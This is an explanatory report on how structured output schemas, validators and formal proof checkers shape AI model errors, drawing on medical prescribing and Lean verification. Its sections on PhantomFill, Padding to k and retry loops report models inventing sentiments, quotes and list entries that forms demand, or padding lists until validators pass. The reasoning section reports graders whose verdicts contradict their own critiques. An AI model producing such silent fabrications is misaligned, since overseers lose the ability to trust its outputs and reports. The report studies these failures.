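Some models fill in optional fields they could leave blank. In *SilentProbe*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models a search tool with twenty settings for tasks that needed only three. On average, the models filled in 5.4. In every call, two models filled in a setting whose value they couldn't know, such as the marker for which page of results to fetch, while five others never did. One model put an asterisk in every field it could see, apparently as a wildcard, although the tool's description didn't mention wildcards.

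The services that received these calls also had silent defaults. One people-search service returned 28,417 vice presidents at companies with 51 to 200 employees when the caller wrote the range as "51,200". When the caller wrote "51-200", the service ignored the setting and returned 160,884 people, the same number as with no size limit, but still reported success as it had for "51,200".

In this study, a stricter format made errors easier to see. The researchers sent deliberately faulty values to services from 27 companies. All 111 faulty calls produced a proper error message when the schema stated the rule in a form that software could check, but 44 of 61 failed silently when only a sentence in the description stated it. Moving the permitted values into a closed list also stopped the models from using wrong terms. They had used a wrong term in all 88 attempts when the description gave only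 examples of the permitted values, and in none of 89 attempts with the closed list.

The AI evidence on defaults is thin. It consists of one benchmark's rules, one traced case, and a side result from a study of search tools. None measures how often a model leaves a default in place when the source document contradicts it, which is the most familiar error with defaults in hospitals. The evidence on required fields is much better.

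### A question with no true answer

In *PhantomFill*, Usman (2026) tested what thirteen models do when a form requires information that the input doesn't contain. In one set of 40 inputs, each social media post came with counts of likes and replies but not the text of the replies, and the model had to describe how people were reacting. Any specific description of the reaction was therefore invented, so Usman could score the forms with a simple program, without judging what was true.

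The input and the question stayed the same while the format changed in three steps:

1. The model answered in two to four sentences of free text.
2. It filled in a JSON form where every field had an escape value, either "insufficient evidence" or `null`.
3. It filled in a JSON form with required fields and no escape values. The form asked for an overall sentiment from a closed list, a minimum number of themes, and a representative quote.

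Usman proposes two rates. The Coerced Fabrication Rate is the share of answers in the third step that give specific values for the unanswerable fields. The Escape Utilization Rate is 100% minus the share of invented answers in the second step, so it measures how often a model uses an escape option when one is available.

| Invented answers (%) | Free text | Form with escape values | Required fields, no escape |
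|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.5 | 2 | 0 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 9 | 13 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55 | 58 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98 | 90 | 90 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88 | 60 | 100 |
| Gemma 4 e4B | 65 | 92 | 100 |
| Seven other open models | 82–100 | 98–100 | 100 |

GPT-5.5 invented an answer in 1 of 40 trials in free text and in all 40 trials with required fields. It reported that opinion was "mixed" and listed three themes from replies it had never seen. This is worse than the trade described at the start, in which a format turns visible errors into silent ones. Here the required fields turned correct answers into silent errors, since in free text GPT-5.5 almost always said, correctly, that there was no reply data.

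Usman concludes that the form itself causes hallucination. The table supports this strongly for GPT-5.5 but only weakly for most of the other models. The nine open models already invented an answer 91% of the time on average in free text, which left little room for the form to increase the rate. Sonnet invented slightly fewer answers in the form than in free text, and Haiku far fewer. GPT-5.5, which showed the large effect, rarely invented answers in free text and followed format instructions very closely. This combination is worrying because a developer who tested GPT-5.5 in free text would have found almost nothing wrong.

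A second test used 20 customer support tickets without call transcripts. GPT-5.5 again invented nothing in free text and something in every required form. It made up the customer's mood in all 20 tickets, for instance choosing "frustrated" for a ticket with high priority and three earlier contacts, but it made up complaints in only 3. It never made up a quote, because the text field let it write "no quote available", which a closed list would not allow. When the tickets included a transcript, GPT-5.5 and the three Claude models filled in every field correctly.

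The inputs are artificial, and Usman ran the commercial models through their companies' coding tools, which may add hidden instructions. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 were the newest models in the test, and both companies have released stronger ones since, so the individual percentages are probably out of date. The three Claude models behaved so differently from one another that it would be unwise to assume, without testing, that a newer model does better.

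### Models that break the form

Haiku scored 0% with required fields because it refused to fill in the form in all 40 trials and wrote an explanation in ordinary sentences instead. Opus refused in 39 of 53 trials. Such a refusal is the best available response for a person reading the output, but it crashes a program expecting JSON, a problem Usman calls the "refusal tax". Of all the combinations of model and form, only GPT-5.5 with escape values produced no inventions and no broken forms.

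Opus sometimes refused in a better way. On the support tickets, it returned valid JSON in its own layout, with one field marking the data as insufficient and another giving the reason. This still doesn't fit the developer's schema, but a program could at least read it and pass the ticket to a person.

Whether a model refuses can also depend on the subject. In the social media task, Sonnet invented the mood of a crowd in 90% of trials, but it refused to fill in the ticket form for all 20 untranscribed calls. The ticket form asked for a customer's exact words, which may have made it more obvious that any answer would be invented. A developer who tested Sonnet only on tickets would have wrongly expected it to refuse on social media posts too.

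Constrained decoding removes the option to refuse. Usman tested it on five small open models, which invented answers in 98% to 100% of trials. But those models had filled in the form every time even without it, so the result doesn't show what Haiku would write if it couldn't refuse.

An AI agent that needs a missing value for a tool call can usually ask the user for it. *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (2026) included 34 cases where the user had left out something the tool required. All six models tested gave correctly formatted responses almost every time, but their scores on these cases ranged from 0.50 to 0.91. One of the two top scorers was too cautious on requests where it should have reused a value from earlier in the conversation. It asked for information it already had and scored 0.71 on these requests, while the best models scored 0.95.

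### Lists with a minimum length

Most real documents contain some of what a form asks for, but not always enough. Barali and Paudel (2026), in *Padding to k*, studied this with 558 documents, including emails, receipts, job ads and medical case reports, each containing zero to six items of the requested kind. They asked models for lists of at least 1, 3 or 5 items. They ran eight open-weight models on their own hardware and six more on hosted services as a reference.

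One email about legal costs made one request, for an estimate of how the recipient's time would be spent. When the schema required at least three requests, Qwen3.5-9B returned that one, a sentence saying the accounting group knew the estimate was only a guess, and "Thanks, Alan". On a receipt for one item, the same model added "SUB TOTAL" and "GRAND TOTAL" as purchases.

The main results come from documents that held fewer items than the minimum. With no minimum, 34.5% of the lists had too many items because models make ordinary extraction errors. Showing a minimum in the prompt without enforcing it in software raised this to 55.4%, and enforcing the minimum with constrained decoding raised it to 90.1%. The 90.1% is expected because the software hardly allowed a list shorter than the minimum. The 55.4% is more informative because the models could have returned fewer items.

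To exclude ordinary errors, Barali and Paudel also did an analysis using only documents where a model had returned exactly the right number of items without a minimum. Showing the same model a minimum made it pad 35.2% of those lists, while showing it a maximum, which changes the prompt about as much, made it pad only 5.0%.

Minimums of 3 or 5 are rare. Among 9,542 real schemas, only 0.3% required two or more entries in an open list of text or objects, while 7.7% required at least one. The `reasons` field in the invented drug order has a minimum of one. On the 105 documents with nothing to find, models returned at least one false entry 34.9% of the time with no minimum, 42.3% when shown a minimum of one, and 82.4% when that minimum was enforced. If the same pattern holds for doctors' reasons, an order form with an enforced minimum would usually contain a reason even when the doctor gave none.

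The obvious check is to search the source document for each entry. Only 0.6% of invented entries passed this check. But most of the padding was real text from the document that was the wrong kind of item, like the sign-off in the email. When the model was shown a minimum number of entries, 46.6% of all extra entries passed. The check also rejected about a fifth of the true entries, partly because some tasks asked for a summary rather than a copy.

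Some padding is easier for a person to notice. When asked for at least five drugs from a case report that mentioned three, Ministral 3 14B listed all three and added a contrast agent and a sedative, each followed by "(if applicable)". A doctor would understand that remark as a sign of doubt, but a program would probably store both additions as drugs along with the other three.

### Sending the error back

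If an answer doesn't fit the schema, many software libraries send it back to the model with the validator's error message for another attempt. This is a sensible way to repair a missing bracket, but when a document contains one item and the schema requires three, a truthful list fails the check.

Barali and Paudel sent back every readable list that had fewer items than the minimum shown. For documents with too few items to meet that minimum, the table gives the share of lists that had more items than the correct list, before and after one retry.

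| Lists longer than the truth (%) | Before the retry | After the retry |
|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 10.0 | 69.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 11.2 | 44.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 14.0 | 78.3 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 21.5 | 81.6 |

For Qwen, the number of padded lists rose from about 64 to 441 out of 639, while the developer would have seen the validation errors clear up. All of Kimi K3's short lists met the minimum after the retry, so its record would have looked perfect.

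Letting the model reason before answering didn't prevent padding either. When shown a minimum number of items, Qwen3.5-9B padded 43% to 47% of its lists when it answered directly and 81% to 83% when it reasoned first. A search for certain phrases suggests that in nearly nine out of ten padded cases, its reasoning mentioned that the document had too few items. An overseer who read the reasoning could have caught many of these errors, but they weren't visible in the finished list.

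### Is the model only following instructions?

A developer who writes `minItems: 3` has asked for three items, so it may seem unfair to blame a model for supplying them. That is largely true of GPT-5.5 in the *PhantomFill* test. The model used the escape value every time the schema included one, and invented an answer only when the schema's author had left it no way to give the true one.

The objection is weaker for the open models, which kept inventing answers even when the schema let them report insufficient evidence. In Usman's test with constrained decoding, "insufficient evidence" was a legal value, but in about 200 trials the five small models never used an escape value for the sentiment, the themes or the quote. They used one 12 times for a less important field about how controversial the post was. Usman takes this as a sign that the models detect the option but don't choose it when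 it would replace an answer. A simpler explanation is that they didn't detect that the question was unanswerable, since they also invented answers in 82% to 100% of free-text trials.

For lists, the prompt's instruction to "List all the requests" conflicted with the schema's requirement of at least three. Barali and Paudel decided in advance that a correct answer should follow the prompt, because a developer writes a schema once for all documents, before seeing any of them. They concede that padding is partly instruction-following, and their control tests support this. When a document already held enough items, a minimum didn't make the lists longer. When the prompt added that fewer items would be fine, seven of the eight main models returned shorter lists than they had with the minimum alone.

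It is hard to predict which instruction a model will follow when two conflict. Lin (2026), in *Your Prompt Is Not the Only Prompt*, had models sort short workplace messages into four categories with made-up names. The prompt defined the categories correctly, but the descriptions in the schema swapped the definitions. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy fell from 52.5% to 7.1%, well below the 25% expected from guessing, so it was mostly following the schema. GPT-5.5's accuracy fell from 100% to 73.3%, and GPT-5.4's hardly changed.

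Usman found the same kind of conflict with an instruction not to infer sentiment. In free text, the instruction cut inventions from 39% to 4% in an earlier version of the task. With required fields, it made no difference to four of six models, including GPT-5.5, though each model had only ten trials. A company could confirm that such an instruction works in free text, then lose most of its benefit when it switches to required fields.

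If the objection is right, the fault lies with whoever wrote the schema, not with the model, and the developer should fix the schema. The overseer still receives the same invented mood or padded list and can't see which instruction the model followed.

### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy for padded lists is to remove the minimum, but minimums do have a benefit. Barali and Paudel measured how many true items each version of the task missed as well as how many lists were too long:

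| Version of the task | Lists longer than the truth (%) | True items left out (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| No number given | 34.5 | 17.0 |
| "Up to 3" or "up to 5" in the prompt | 42.7 | 20.0 |
| Maximum shown in the schema | 35.7 | 20.9 |
| Minimum shown | 55.4 | 18.2 |
| Minimum shown, "fewer is fine" | 31.0 | 24.3 |
| Minimum enforced | 90.1 | 8.6 |
| Minimum enforced, "N/A" allowed | 51.0 | 13.6 |

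Models missed the fewest true items under the enforced minimum, because having to write more entries led them to include more of the right ones. An enforced minimum may be a good choice if a person will review the list and can easily delete what doesn't belong, but it is a bad choice if a program acts on every entry. There is little reason to use a shown minimum, since it increased padding without helping models find more true items.

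Telling the model that fewer items are fine removed the padding effect on average, but it made models leave out nearly a quarter of the true items, so it partly replaced one silent error with another. Even with this instruction, four of the hosted models, including Kimi K3, returned longer lists than they did with no minimum. Barali and Paudel did not test adding the instruction to a retry message, though developers could easily do so.

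An escape value such as "N/A" adds one option to the schema, and it eliminated invented answers for GPT-5.5. It helped smaller models much less, and some used it too often. Allowing "N/A" reduced the share of lists that Ministral 3 14B padded from 97.2% under the plain enforced minimum to 24.3%, but the share of true items it left out rose from 9.9% to 29.4%. An escape value is worth adding to almost any required closed list, but developers need to test it on inputs that contain the answer as well as on inputs that lack it.

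Changing a closed list to a text field lets the model express doubt, as GPT-5.5 did with the missing quotes. However, a program that reads the field could record "no quote available" as something the customer said. Text fields also let a model invent values that a closed list would block. In *The Semantic Training Gap* (2026), Qwen3-32B used factory analysis tools whose settings accepted any text, and it made up 43% of the identifiers it supplied over 72 calls. It once searched for failures at BOND-1, a station that didn't exist, found no records, and reported that the station's quality was excellent.

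In Lin's test, requiring a reasoning field before the answer raised accuracy by 15 to 24 points for the models that had room to improve. Every message in the test had a correct category, so the result is weak evidence about questions with no answer.

Usman suggests training models to return a short machine-readable refusal when they can't fill a required field honestly, as Opus did with some of the tickets. Developers don't have to wait for such training, because a schema can allow a refusal instead of the completed form. Someone then has to deal with the refusals, as the pharmacist had to phone the doctor about the illegible dose.

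## What a form leaves out, and fields that contradict each other

Suppose the doctor who prescribed amoxicillin for the sinus infection had added, "but only start it if you're no better by Friday". A free-text answer could include that condition. None of the six fields in the invented order form is meant for it, and the line `additionalProperties: false` in the schema stops a model from adding a seventh. The model can leave the condition out or put it in `reasons`, which accepts any text. Either way the form is valid, and a pharmacy computer that acts only on the drug and the dose will treat it as an order for today.

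The usual remedy is a comment field. Hospital ordering systems often have one, but a comment can contradict the rest of the order.

### What prescribers put in the comment box

Brown, Mulcaster and colleagues reviewed 34 studies of computerized provider order entry (CPOE) in *A Systematic Review Of The Types And Causes Of Prescribing Errors* and found that doctors work around inflexible ordering screens. The doctor picks a ready-made order such as "give twice daily", then types a comment telling the nurse to give the drug three times daily. This is more likely with complicated courses, such as those for prednisolone, a steroid that patients often stop by lowering the dose in steps, which is hard to enter in fixed fields. The doctor knows that the structured part of such an order is wrong when entering it.

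Later edits can also introduce contradictions. *Effect of EHR User Interface Changes on Internal Prescription Discrepancies* (Turchin, Sawarkar and colleagues, 2014) describes prescriptions whose comment and fields agreed until somebody edited one but not the other.

A missing field explains only some comments. ECRI's *Time to Rethink the Use of Free-Text Notes in E-Prescriptions?* summarizes an analysis of 26,341 prescriptions with notes, sent to pharmacies in one week of 2013. In 66.1% of them, the note contained information that already had a field in the national prescribing standard. Adding fields wouldn't empty the comment box, because many prescribers don't use the fields they have, or their software doesn't offer them.

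Prescription cancellations show how this happens. An electronic message for cancelling a prescription has existed in the US since 2010, but it works only if the doctor's software and the pharmacy's both support it, and for years few did. Yang, Ward-Charlerie and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of medication therapy discontinuation orders in new electronic prescriptions*, searched 1.4 million new prescriptions from a week in 2016 and found 9,735 with a cancellation or change typed into a text field, for example "This is a dose increase. Discontinue 10 mg dose." That is 0.7% of the prescriptions searched, or roughly 28,500 a day on a network that carried 4.1 million new prescriptions daily. If the pharmacist misses the note, the patient may get both the old dose and the new one.

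Most of these instructions were in the notes field, but eight were in the field for the drug. One of the eight read "Cancel Brillinta order". When a form has no proper place for something, people tend to type it somewhere else. AHRQ PSNet describes a 2020 study of 26,000 free-text orders. Orders of this type were meant for anything except medication, but over 42% of them contained medication information.

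### How often the comment and the order disagree

Singh, Mani and colleagues (2009) asked pharmacists at a hospital to report every prescription whose comment contradicted its structured fields (*Prescription errors and outcomes related to inconsistent information*). In four months, the pharmacists reported 532 of 55,992 new prescriptions (0.95%). The contradictions most often involved the dose, and about 20% of the errors could have caused moderate to severe harm.

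The researchers also looked for contradictions that pharmacists had not reported. According to Managed Healthcare Executive's *Inconsistent communication within CPOE poses significant safety risks* (2009), they reviewed 491 randomly selected prescriptions with comments and found contradictions in 26 (5.3%), none of which pharmacists had reported. They estimated that such unreported cases made up about 1% of all prescriptions, including refills. If the rate was the same among new prescriptions, pharmacists reported only about half of the contradictions. Pharmacists may have noticed more than they reported, because 12 of the hospital's 45 did not take part, and some of those who did may have resolved a problem without reporting it.

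Other hospitals had higher rates. Palchuk, Fang and colleagues (2010), in *An unintended consequence of electronic prescriptions*, reviewed 2,914 prescriptions containing free text and found contradictions in 16.1%. They judged that 16.8% of these could lead to a hospital admission or death, or about 1 in 37 of the prescriptions reviewed. These ratings describe what could happen if someone followed the wrong version. The study didn't count how many patients were harmed.

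Turchin and colleagues used software to compare the comment with the fields in 954,446 prescriptions written between 2004 and 2011. The software flagged 18.4% as contradictory. It found 76% of the contradictions that human reviewers found, and 84% of its flags were right, so the true rate was probably about 20%.

A contradiction is visible, though, to someone who reads both parts. A pharmacist who sees "1 capsule three times a day" next to "take 2 tablets three times a day" knows something is wrong and can phone the doctor. Turchin and colleagues cite earlier research in which patients with contradictory prescriptions for the blood thinner warfarin may have had fewer serious bleeds. They suggest that pharmacists who noticed the conflict were more likely to talk to the patient.

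This works only if someone reads the comment. Kazi, Handley and colleagues (2024), in *Free Text as Part of Electronic Health Record Orders*, analyzed 329 safety reports from Pennsylvania that mentioned free-text instructions. In 62 of them, the comment contradicted the order or other information. In 25, staff hadn't seen the comment, and in another 11 they couldn't view it. The error reached the patient in 73.9% of the reports, but that isn't a failure rate, because people don't file safety reports about comments that worked. Brown and colleagues describe messages that lost part of their text because the pharmacy's text box was a different size from the prescriber's.

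### What free text leaves out

Hospitals still have good reason to use forms, because a form can make people supply details they would forget when writing freely. *Understanding the Nature of Medication Errors in an ICU* reports that more than half of the prescriptions contained an error even though the unit used computerized physician order entry (CPOE). 94% of the errors were omissions, such as the route or the fluid for diluting a drug, which the software let doctors leave out. Nurses intercepted 93% of the prescription errors, but they had to check one order at a time, and required fields would have spared them much of that work.

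Free text is also hard to standardize. *Quality and Variability of Patient Directions in Electronic Prescriptions* notes that prescribers can express "Take one capsule once every day" in many ways, some of them confusing enough to need a phone call. Another study, described on AHRQ PSNet, found that about half of the directions on electronic prescriptions had at least one quality issue, and that pharmacy staff spent considerable time correcting them.

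So the form and the comment each record information that the other tends to lose. The form is better at making sure someone enters a dose, but the comment is more likely to say that the dose applies only from Friday.

### A reason beside an answer

In AI outputs, the free-text field usually holds a reason. The allergy form from earlier might come back like this:

```
reason:  The doctor never discussed past reactions.
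risk:    medium
```

A person who read both lines would distrust the second. A program that sorts patients by risk reads only "medium".

The same thing happens on a large scale when developers use one AI model to grade another. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, describe a common arrangement in which the grading model checks an answer against a list of criteria, and for each one writes a critique and a verdict of true or false. The verdicts then become a reward that trains the other model:

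$$r = \frac{\sum_k w_k\,\mathbf{1}[z_k = \text{True}]}{\sum_k \max(w_k, 0)}$$

Here $z_k$ is the verdict on criterion $k$ and $w_k$ is that criterion's weight. The critique does not appear in the formula. Suppose one criterion is "gives the right dose", with a weight of 5 out of a total of 10. If the grader writes that the dose is twice the correct one but returns "True", the reward is 0.5 too high, and training pushes the model towards the wrong dose.

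*RealMath-Eval* (2026) compared AI and expert scores for students' mathematics. In two of its example cases, the AI grader identified the student's key error but still gave too high a score. Anyone who kept only the score would not have known that the grader had found the error.

Even a correct label can leave out something an overseer would want to know. For *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026), people judged whether a statement followed from a text and then from a picture. One annotator answered "neutral" both times, for the text because a girl was playing and not learning a new program, and for the picture because her parents weren't in it. A checker would have to look for different things to confirm these two identical labels.

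### How often models contradict themselves

Outright contradictions seem to be uncommon. *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets* (2025) sorted models' errors by type. Three quarters came from bad reasoning, and the paper described it as rare for an answer not to follow from the reasoning. *READER* (2026), a system that detects AI-written text and explains its verdicts, never gave an explanation that supported the opposite verdict in the cases evaluated. People are fairly consistent too. In the picture study, the annotator gave the same reason but a different label in only 14 of 850 pairs.

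Comparing a model's reason with its answer reveals an error only when the two disagree. If the model misreads the transcript, both will usually be wrong in the same way. If 5 of every 100 wrong answers came with a reason that contradicted them, even a perfect comparison would find those 5 errors and miss the other 95.

A critique can also agree with its verdict for the wrong reason. Zhang and colleagues had another model audit whether each critique supported its verdict. In seven of eight settings, the two matched better when the grader gave its verdict before writing the critique. A model that has already answered "True" will tend to write a critique that justifies that answer. Verdict-first grading was also the most accurate order in five of the eight settings, though it made graders answer yes more often, both correctly and incorrectly.

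Putting the reason first doesn't guarantee that the model used it. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) tracked how settled a model's answer was at each step of its written reasoning, and collected about 168,000 steps where the text and this internal measure didn't match. In the largest group, which made up 37% to 75% of the mismatches depending on the model, the answer had already settled and the model went on writing plausible steps that hardly affected it. Three AI judges who saw only the text mostly agreed with one another, but they put 82% of the cases they inspected into a different category, so the text alone evidently didn't show them what had happened.

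None of these studies measured what happens when a form blocks the honest answer but leaves room for an honest comment. In most of these tasks, the model could give the answer its reasoning supported. The allergy form and the forms without escape values in Usman's *PhantomFill* don't allow that. Contradictions between the answer and the comment ought to be much more common in such cases, and comparing the two could be very useful.

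### Does reading the reasoning help?

An overseer who reads the reasoning might still catch errors that don't involve a contradiction, by spotting a bad step. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) tested this with AI judges, which had to decide whether answers to factual questions were right. Only 35.6% of the answers were. From the published rates, the share of wrong answers that each judge caught works out as follows for four of the eight judges:

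| Wrong answers caught (%) | Answer only | Answer and reasoning |
|---|---:|---:|
| GLM4-Z1-32B | 77 | 25 |
| GPT-4o | 68 | 62 |
| Qwen3-8B | 43 | 9 |
| Llama3-70B | 37 | 19 |

All eight judges caught fewer errors and became less accurate overall when they could see the reasoning. They rejected fewer right answers, but mainly because they accepted nearly every answer. Long, fluent arguments apparently persuaded them. These judges are old models, and GPT-4o, the most accurate of them, declined relatively little, so a current model might do better.

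*Finding Errors Is Not Enough* (2026) reached a similar result by another method. A model labelled the sentiment of texts and returned with each label an explanation and structured fields. The researchers tested whether these extras helped to verify the label and found no reliable gain. They add that other explanations might still help.

Both studies used software as the reader. A pharmacist with the transcript open can check a reason against what the doctor said, which is a different task from deciding whether an argument sounds right. Keeping the reason is therefore useful because it shows a person what to check in the transcript, but reading the reason is a poor substitute for checking.

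### Three designs

The simplest design has no comment field. Software can then check every item, and no comment can contradict it. But a qualification such as "only from Friday" is lost or ends up in a field meant for something else, as "Cancel Brillinta order" did. Redwood, Rajakumar and colleagues' *Does the implementation of an electronic prescribing system create unintended medication errors?* (2011) describes a case at an English hospital where staff typed in a drug as free text and the software attached a wrong default route. A form without comments therefore needs an escape value that sends the order to a person.

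A comment field that nobody checks is probably the worst choice for orders that software carries out automatically. The program ignores the comment, but the writer believes they have passed the message on. The field's only advantage is that an investigator can find the comment later.

The third design compares the comment with the fields automatically. Human reviewers found 201 contradictions in 1,000 prescriptions with comments. At its published accuracy, Turchin and colleagues' software would raise about 182 alerts to review, 153 of them correct and 29 false, and would miss 48 contradictions. The software used hand-written rules, and a current language model would presumably do better.

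For AI outputs, the comparison can be simple. *Training-free retrieval-augmented generation with reinforced reasoning for flood damage nowcasting* (2026) uses a short program to search the model's explanation for the damage level it implies and compare that with the level in the answer. As a precaution, the program counts an explanation too vague to imply a level as a mismatch.

An alert should send the output to a person instead of automatically rejecting it, because the explanation may be wrong even when the answer is right. In *What Do Rationales Communicate?* (2026), researchers corrupted the explanations that one model passed to another. The second model could often still answer correctly because it could read the answer directly from the evidence.

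Developers can also prevent some contradictions. In 2006 the designers of the ordering system that Turchin and colleagues studied added "as directed" to the drop-down list for frequency, so that doctors with complicated instructions could point to the comment instead of leaving a false value in the field. Contradictions fell by about 195 a month in monthly samples of roughly 10,000 prescriptions. They fell by another 145 with a pop-up reminder that the field and the comment shouldn't conflict. Together, the two drops lowered the rate by about 3 percentage points, from near 20%. There was no control group, so other changes may have contributed.

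An AI form could offer "see comment" in the same way. The option has drawbacks, since software can't check a frequency of "as directed" against a safe maximum, and some models may overuse "see comment", as they did "N/A". But a program can recognize the value and hold the order until someone has read the comment.

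## What validators and human reviewers catch

Suppose an AI system writes the amoxicillin order with a dose of 250 mg when the doctor said "five hundred". A developer could put the order through six kinds of check, listed here from weakest to strongest. (The third assumes that the form also has a field for the total amount of the drug.)

| Check | Rule | An error it catches | The 250 mg order |
|---|---|---|---|
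| Syntax | The answer is readable JSON | A missing bracket | Passes |
| Type and range | The dose is a number from 125 to 1,000 | A dose of 5,000 mg | Passes |
| Agreement between fields | Dose × times per day × days equals the total | A dose of 250 mg with a total of 10,500 mg | Passes |
| Occurrence in the source | The transcript contains the dose | A dose nobody mentioned | Fails |
| Execution | The pharmacy's test system can process the order | A drug the pharmacy doesn't stock | Passes |
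| Formal proof | The pharmacy's software can never dispense more than a daily maximum | A bug that doubles large doses | Passes |

The order passes the three weakest checks because 250 is a number in the permitted range and the model calculated the total from the wrong dose. Searching the transcript catches the error because nobody said 250. But the order would also pass the two strongest checks, since the pharmacy's software can process 250 mg as easily as 500 mg and neither dose is near the maximum.

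A check removes only the errors that its rules cover. A stronger check gives more assurance that an answer follows those rules, but it doesn't necessarily cover more kinds of error.

Even the transcript search caught the error by luck. If the doctor had said "you had 250 last time, so let's try 500", the search would have found 250 and let the order through, just as it let through much of the padding that Barali and Paudel studied. Execution can miss errors too, as when the factory search for a station that didn't exist ran without an error.

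Extra checks help most when they catch different errors. Two checks that each catch 60% of errors could together catch anything from 60% to 100%, depending on how much they overlap.

### Seventeen million lines of proof

Mathematics provides the strongest case for constrained formats. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Computers normally do the checking because there are so many steps. Lean is a language for writing such proofs, and Mathlib is its main library of definitions and theorems.

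On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Anthropic's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. Reading it at five seconds a line would take about 12 years of full-time work, and the reader would probably still miss something.

The hypothesis itself is short. It concerns the zeta function, written ζ, which is closely connected to the distribution of prime numbers. For any complex number $s$,

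$$\zeta(s) = 0 \ \text{ and } \ s \neq -2, -4, -6, \ldots \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \operatorname{Re}(s) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

where $\operatorname{Re}(s)$ is the real part of $s$. The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct on four grounds:

1. The formal statement is the right one. It is Mathlib's own, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.
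2. The code compiles, which means that Lean can process it without errors. Dozens of people had confirmed this.
3. The code proves exactly that statement and not a similar one. Two independent tools compared the two.
4. The proof is valid. Several proof checkers accepted it, including Lean's official one and others that third parties had written in different programming languages.

Using several checkers guards against bugs in any one of them. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes a bug in older versions of Lean that could report success without properly checking a proof. At least three of the proofs credited to an AI system called DeepSeek-Prover-V2 had passed because of this bug. Two of the checkers used on the Riemann proof come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false proof. The checkers worked on an exported copy, so any malicious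 code in the original files couldn't affect them.

*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) lists further checks. The proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms (assumptions accepted without proof). The Mathlib files match the official copies byte for byte. Without that comparison, someone could in principle have altered the definition of the zeta function unnoticed, since the statement would look the same. One independent checker processed the entire proof in about 28 minutes.

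People had to judge only whether one line, together with the definitions behind it, matches the hypothesis. Unlike with a free-text proof of that length, they could rely on the other 17 million lines without reading them or trusting the person or model that wrote them.

It also helped that other people had written the statement before the proof existed. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had reported adding it to Mathlib more than a year earlier. A model that writes both the statement and the proof can make the statement easier to prove.

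The certificate covers the Lean code but not any accompanying explanation in ordinary language. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) argues that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, doesn't correspond to the written proof. The formal theorem still holds, but a mathematician who studies the written version may be reading a different argument from the one Lean checked.

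Bastounis and colleagues also show that resolving every ambiguity in mathematical prose is harder than deciding whether any given program will ever stop (the halting problem), which no computer can do in general. Their result rules out a program that translates all mathematical texts faithfully, but it doesn't prevent an expert from confirming a one-line statement.

### Proving the wrong statement

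*The Faithfulness Gap* shows how small a mismatch can be. The *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) example is a standard theorem that a continuous function on a compact set (roughly, one that is closed and bounded) reaches a maximum. Three formal versions all compile:

| Version | Formal statement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | If *K* is compact and not empty, some *x* in *K* has *f(y)* ≤ *f(x)* for every *y* in *K* | The intended theorem |
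| Missing condition | The same, but *K* may be empty | False, because an empty set has no maximum |
| Swapped order | For every *y* in *K*, some *x* in *K* has *f(y)* ≤ *f(x)* | True but trivial, because *x* can equal *y* |

Someone will probably notice the false version eventually, because nobody can prove it. The trivial version is more dangerous because any proof checker would correctly accept its one-step proof, and a reader who saw only "proof checked" would think the real theorem had been proved.

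Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a similar example with Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem is about positive whole numbers, but Lean's natural numbers include 0. A version stated for natural numbers is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

Other mismatches arise because a type has no room for the true answer, much like a closed list with no escape value. Lean's natural numbers don't include −1, so subtracting 3 from 2 gives 0. Division by zero also gives 0. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks for such problems on five collections of Lean exercises and their variants, about 10,000 problems in all. The checks raised 4,833 warnings, and a computer could confirm a defect for 398 of them, for instance by finding a counterexample. The number of warnings isn't an error rate, since the variants repeat many of the same problems and some warnings are false alarms.

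Software of this kind can't determine what the author meant. In one exercise, the formal version omitted the textbook's condition that a space is finite-dimensional, which the result depends on. Finding that omission requires comparing the formal version with the textbook.

Experts who make this comparison still miss errors. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026) spent ten months writing formal versions of the main theorems of 50 research papers. They reviewed every one in depth, then asked AI models to audit them. The audits found mistakes in 11 of the 50. For another 7, the published theorem lacked a condition, usually a trivial one. The team fixed everything before release, and nobody has reported a mismatch since.

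Browning and colleagues also report that Formal Conjectures, a public collection of mostly open problems, held 3,604 formal statements in October 2026, and that its maintainers had accepted 511 corrections of mismatches. According to *Formal Conjectures* (2026), the maintainers periodically run AI systems on the statements, which either solves a problem or shows that its statement needs revising.

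The formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis is unusually easy to check because Mathlib already had the definitions it needs. Xena describes a proposed formal statement of the Hodge conjecture that depends on more than 10,000 lines of new code. For a recent AI-generated proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the crucial definitions take up about 5,600 lines, and the blogger had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. The best evidence that the classification is stated correctly is that the proof succeeded.

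A reader can also mistake a proof of a smaller result for a proof of the main one. When OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers in October 2026, 290 of the theorems came with Lean code. For about 38 of those, the code didn't state the paper's main theorem, and Xena points out that OpenAI never claimed that it did. One paper proves a conjecture open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary.

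### Sending compiler errors back to the model

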